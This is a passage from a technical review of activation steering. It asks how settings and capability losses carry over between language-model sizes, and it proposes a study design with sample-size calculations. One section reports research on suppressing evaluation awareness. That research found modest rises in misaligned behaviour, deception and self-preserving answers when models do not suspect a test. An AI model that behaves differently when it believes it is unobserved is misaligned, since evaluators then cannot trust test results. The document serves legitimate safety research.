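This affects any measure that divides capability lost by behaviour gained. If the 1B and 8B models lost the same number of MMLU points, the 8B model's loss per unit of behaviour gained would be nearly six times the 1B model's on sentiment and almost 30% lower on spam.

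## What a result at one size allows one to predict at another

A developer who has steered an 8B model without much damage might want to draw any of three conclusions about a 70B model:

1. The same method will work there, once someone has chosen new settings.
2. The same setting, such as a coefficient of 2 at the middle layer, will be safe there.
3. The capability loss will follow a curve fitted to smaller models.

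Predicting that a steering method will work at a new model size requires successes at several other sizes, preferably in more than one model family. Predicting which setting will work also requires a unit of steering strength that does equal damage at every size. Extrapolating a curve requires losses measured in the same way at many sizes, and a test on a size left out of the fit. Published experiments support some predictions about methods, but hardly any about settings or curves.

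### Choosing the vector, layer and strength again

A steering vector from Llama 2 7B has half as many numbers as the residual stream of Llama 2 70B, so a developer cannot add one to the other. Equal widths would not solve the problem, because each training run arranges its directions differently, and the 100th number in one model does not correspond to the 100th in another. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports transferring a vector between models with a matrix that translates one model's activations into the other's. A random matrix gave an accuracy of only 6.2%. A developer with a good translation matrix would still have to find a suitable layer and a safe strength.

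The best layer can vary widely between sizes within one model family. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for the layer whose activations best separate tests from real use. In Gemma 3 chat models, it was 44% of the way through the 1B model, 39% through the 4B and 34% through the 12B. In Qwen3, it was 52% of the way through the 0.6B model, 11% through the 4B and 85% through the 14B. The detectors were only moderately accurate, so some of this variation is probably noise, and the best layer for detecting something need not be the best for steering it. Still, the pattern differs from the one for concepts such as Paris, for which steering worked best at about 80% depth in all five Qwen3 sizes, so a rule about depth that holds for one behaviour may fail for another.

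Steering strength is even harder to carry over from one model size to another. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models at a layer slightly before the middle and measured strength relative to the norm of the residual stream. For each behaviour, they looked for the highest strength that did not make the text much less predictable or too repetitive. The table gives the lowest and highest of these limits for each model.

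| Model | Strength limit, across behaviours |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8% to 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% to 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% to 80% |

Every behaviour in Qwen2.5 7B tolerated a strength of 30%, five times the highest limit in Gemma 3 4B. A relative strength that works in one family may therefore not work in another. One possible reason is that a few very large values make up much of the length of Gemma's activation vectors. An edit could then be small relative to the whole vector but large relative to the part that later layers use.

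The larger of the two Gemma models tolerated stronger edits, which fits the view that larger models generally do. But this is only one pair of models, and the limits are the strengths up to which text stayed fluent, not the strengths at which benchmark scores held up. The limits also varied more than sevenfold between behaviours in the 4B model. The team had steered three behaviours in that model at 2% before finding that the text stayed fluent only up to 0.8%. Even within one model, a strength that suits one behaviour can be wrong for another.

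### The safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example of a safe range of steering strengths. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features, mostly related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. MMLU accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The safe range was mostly the same on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

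One example shows how steering too strongly can degrade a model's output. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model used both "he" and "she" without steering. At a factor of 5 on a feature for awareness of gender bias, it used "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At a factor of 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence, and ended with a garbled word.

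The boundary at 5 is approximate. The team tested only nine factors across a span of 40 and estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers to each question, which made the curves fluctuate even near zero. A factor inside the range could also have side effects that neither benchmark measures. Moving the gender feature from −5 to 5 raised a measure of gender bias by 10% and a measure of age bias by 13%.

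The numbers −5 and 5 mean nothing in another model, or even in the same model with another SAE. An SAE can express the same contribution from a feature, its activation times its direction d, in more than one way:

8 × d = 4 × (2d)

If one SAE uses the direction d and another uses 2d, both can reproduce the activation equally well, but adding five times the direction moves the residual stream twice as far with the second SAE. Researchers usually fix the length of d by convention, but conventions differ. A new SAE would also learn different features, and a new model would have residual stream vectors of a different length. Anthropic used one SAE and did not test how the SAE's size affected the results.

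Converting the factors into relative strength would help, but the contrast between Gemma and Qwen shows it would not be enough. Even within a single model, over a quarter of the settings that met Raj's 3-point limit failed on fresh data. Settings carried to another size will probably fail more often.

The general shape of the result, a fairly flat stretch followed by a sharp fall, does carry over. Soo and colleagues also found it in Gemma 2 2B. It is reasonable to expect such a bend in another model, but one has to measure where it is. Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's size, so the experiment on it cannot provide a point on a curve of loss against size.

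### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Developers suppress evaluation awareness in deployed models to see whether the models behave worse when they do not suspect a test. If their behavior changes, the models may have stopped suspecting a test, or the edit may have reduced their capabilities. Benchmark scores under the same edit would help distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on such suppression in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression in a later model led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic also reported a slightly larger, though still modest, effect on deception in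 Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

These accounts describe changes in behaviour but give no MMLU or GSM8K scores for the suppressed models, so they don't show whether the edit also reduced the models' knowledge or reasoning ability. Anthropic also raises the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognizes misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. If so, suppression would remove a useful skill, and a general knowledge test would probably not detect the loss.

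The question is becoming more pressing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors did, although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Nayan and colleagues measured how steering affected capability in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They steered it at layers 4, 9 and 15 simultaneously, in both directions.

| Test | Unsteered | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
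|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| MMLU (500 questions) | 61.4% | 59.8% | 60.2% |

With suppression, the model got about 25 fewer answers right on GSM8K. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be √132, or about 11 answers, so the loss is probably real. On MMLU the model got 8 fewer right, and the same assumption gives a standard error of 7, so chance could easily explain the loss. Scores fell with steering in both directions, which suggests that the edit itself did some damage, whatever belief it induced. Steering with a random vector of equal length could have tested this, but the team ran that control only on other tasks.

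The suppression was also incomplete. The unsteered model classified 78.7% of test transcripts as evaluations, and the suppressed model still classified 51.8% that way. The share of real conversations classified as evaluations fell too, from 67.1% to 46.3%. The gap between the two shares narrowed from about 12 points to about 6, but steering with a random vector narrowed it almost as much, so general disruption may have caused part of the model's lost ability to tell tests from real use.

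Studies of larger open models report the effects of steering without matching measurements of capability loss. Nayan and colleagues cite an experiment on QwQ 32B in which steering lowered the share of replies that stated awareness from 17.8% to 0.8%, a far more thorough suppression than they achieved. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the awareness direction from Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its rate of self-preserving answers, while steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. A small capability loss at 8B under partial suppression does not show how much a 32B or 49B model would lose under complete suppression.

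Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, came closer to comparing sizes by steering Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models at two sizes each. Their results mostly concern strengthening awareness, because at least 93.9% of the unsteered replies in every model showed none, which left little to suppress. On a scale from 0 to 3, steering raised stated awareness by about 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Size may not explain this difference, because the effect of steering also grew with each successive stage of Olmo's training, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

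Qwen3 32B returned empty text at some settings, which Heidari and colleagues marked on their plots and left out of the averages. Excluding them is sensible when measuring awareness, but a study of capability loss would have to count every empty reply as a failure.

### Forecasting side effects within one model

Steering one behaviour often changes others too. Ong and colleagues tried to predict these changes before steering. They defined 67 behaviours, such as refusing strictly, asking for clarification and using analogies, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team steered with those vectors, and another language model rated the replies for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

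Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small check, random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007. Most of the variation was in how elaborate or terse the replies became. But two behaviours often affected each other differently. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects.

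The forecast uses three things:

predicted change in behaviour j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, W is a matrix that estimates how activations at the steered layer turn into those four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a direction used to detect behaviour j at that later layer. The team learned W and rⱼ from ordinary, unsteered replies.

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the detector r is (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.2, which predicts an increase. But if W maps v to (0.9, −0.4), the dot product with r becomes 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.22, which predicts a decrease.

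Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. For the tenth of effects it ranked as largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain similarity between vectors scored 66%, 75% and 67% on the tenth of effects that it ranked as largest. Chance could explain the difference between the two methods, though the team describes the forecast's results as substantially better than simple baselines.

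The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a vector. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, which was higher than for plain similarity in every comparison but below the maximum of 0.79 to 0.91 possible given measurement noise. The method was worse at identifying the largest effects than a list of the behaviours that tend to change under any steering.

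All of these forecasts stay within one model, because the vector, the matrix and the detectors come from the same network that the developer intends to steer. To forecast side effects at 70B, a developer would have to run the 70B model on ordinary prompts and build all three again. The forecast would not use results from an 8B model. It would still take less work than measuring the effects directly, since the team needed at most about 2,000 ordinary replies per model for the forecast and about 128,000 steered ones for the direct measurement.

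The measurements do not show a size trend either. The share of behaviour pairs with a significant side effect was 33% in Gemma 3 4B and 49% in Gemma 3 12B, but this difference may not reflect size. The team typically steered the 12B model twice as strongly relative to its stream, so they compare effect sizes only within a model. They also looked for a rule linking the accuracy of W to its usefulness at different layers. A rule fitted on two of the models described Gemma 3 4B well, but the relationship was reversed in Qwen2.5 7B.

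The ratings describe style and conduct, so a developer could not use these forecasts to predict a drop in MMLU score. Predicting that would require a detector for whatever makes the model answer correctly, which is probably much harder to build than a detector for conciseness.

### Extrapolating beyond 70B

Fitting a curve takes more models than the curve has parameters, which the three-model fit for Llama 2 did not have. Even five models would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose someone steers models of 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B, fits a straight line to the MMLU loss per doubling of size, and extends it to 64B. Suppose also that differences between training runs typically move each model's loss 2 points away from the line. That amount is plausible, given how unevenly the losses varied with size among Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models. The 95% interval for the loss at 64B is then the prediction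 plus or minus

3.18 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5 + 4²/10) ≈ 11 points

The 3.18 accounts for estimating the scatter from only five models. The 4 is the number of doublings from the middle of the range, 4B, to 64B, and the 10 measures how widely the five sizes are spread. If the predicted change is a 3-point loss, the actual change could plausibly be anything from an 8-point gain to a 14-point loss. This calculation assumes that the trend is a straight line, and a sudden change above 16B would make the error larger.

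The largest open models with well-documented benchmark losses under steering are the 70B models in the Llama 3 series. Their losses depend so much on the steering method that no single number could represent them on a curve of loss against model size. Herbster and colleagues found that StMP kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of the unsteered score at every strength they tried, while at high strengths their fixed vector lowered it below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

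Open models have meanwhile become much larger. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, has 671B parameters, and Kimi K2, released by Moonshot AI in 2025, has about 1 trillion, some 14 times as many as a 70B Llama. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore uses only about 37B parameters for each token, and Kimi K2 about 32B.

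It is unclear where a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 belongs on a curve fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but uses only about half as many for each token. Its residual stream is also narrower, with 7,168 dimensions against 8,192, and it has 61 layers against 80. Judged by spare dimensions or later layers, it would therefore fall slightly below the 70B model.

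Steering might also damage mixture-of-experts models in a way it cannot damage dense models. The router chooses experts based on the residual stream, so an added vector could send a token to different experts. If the router was already close to choosing a different expert, even a small edit could change the computation abruptly. But training may have made the experts similar enough for this to matter little. Results from dense models cannot show which is true.

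### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would use one model family in at least five sizes, all trained on the same data in the same way and run at the same numerical precision. At each size, the researchers would rebuild the vectors and search for the best layer. They would test both activation addition and directional ablation, since the method can matter as much as the size.

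They would then match strengths by their effect on behaviour. For example, if halving the rate of sycophantic answers takes a relative strength of 10% at 8B and 18% at 70B, the researchers should compare the benchmark losses at those two strengths. Repeating the comparison at a smaller and a larger change in behaviour would show whether the usable window narrows. If no strength halves the rate at some size, that is also a result. The prompts used to choose a setting should differ from those used to measure it.

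Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from disturbance in general, but it cannot rule out that a steering vector just makes the model prefer one answer. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, random vectors left the answers unchanged, but a vector built from randomly shuffled labels scored a nominal 100% by making the model switch every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". A study across sizes should include both controls and change the order of the options in multiple-choice questions.

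The benchmarks should cover factual knowledge, written reasoning and ordinary text, and each model should score well above chance and well below perfect before steering. MMLU might suit the smaller models and MMLU-Pro the larger ones. The middle sizes should be tested on both to connect the two scales.

The number of questions depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If d is the share that switch, detecting a 2-point loss in one model takes roughly

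n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.02² = 19,600 × d

questions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. To find out whether one model loses 2 points more than another, the researchers need about twice as many questions, because both losses are uncertain.

| Answers that switch | Questions to detect a 2-point loss | Questions to detect a 2-point difference between two models' losses |
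|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 7,840 |

These figures apply when the steered and unsteered models answer the same questions. If each model answered a different set and scores were near 75%, detecting a 2-point loss would take about 7,350 questions per set.

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which is enough for every row. GSM8K has only 1,319. If 10% of answers switch, it can reliably detect only differences of at least 3.4 points between two models' losses. The 500 MMLU questions that Nayan and colleagues used could reliably detect only a loss of about 4 points or more in a single model.

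Testing each model on more questions would not remove the differences between training runs. With five models, each twice the size of the last, and the same 2-point scatter as before, the 95% interval for the trend is about ±2 points per doubling, even if every loss is known exactly. Over the four doublings from 1B to 16B, a change of 8 points could therefore go undetected. Repeating the study in three families would narrow the interval to about ±0.8 points per doubling. Once a single model's loss is known to within a point or so, testing more families is a better use of computing time than adding more questions.

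Researchers should fit a curve to the smaller models only, then publish a prediction for the largest model before steering it. A curve that described the smaller models well but missed the largest would be of little use to a developer who wants to predict the effects of steering at an untested size.
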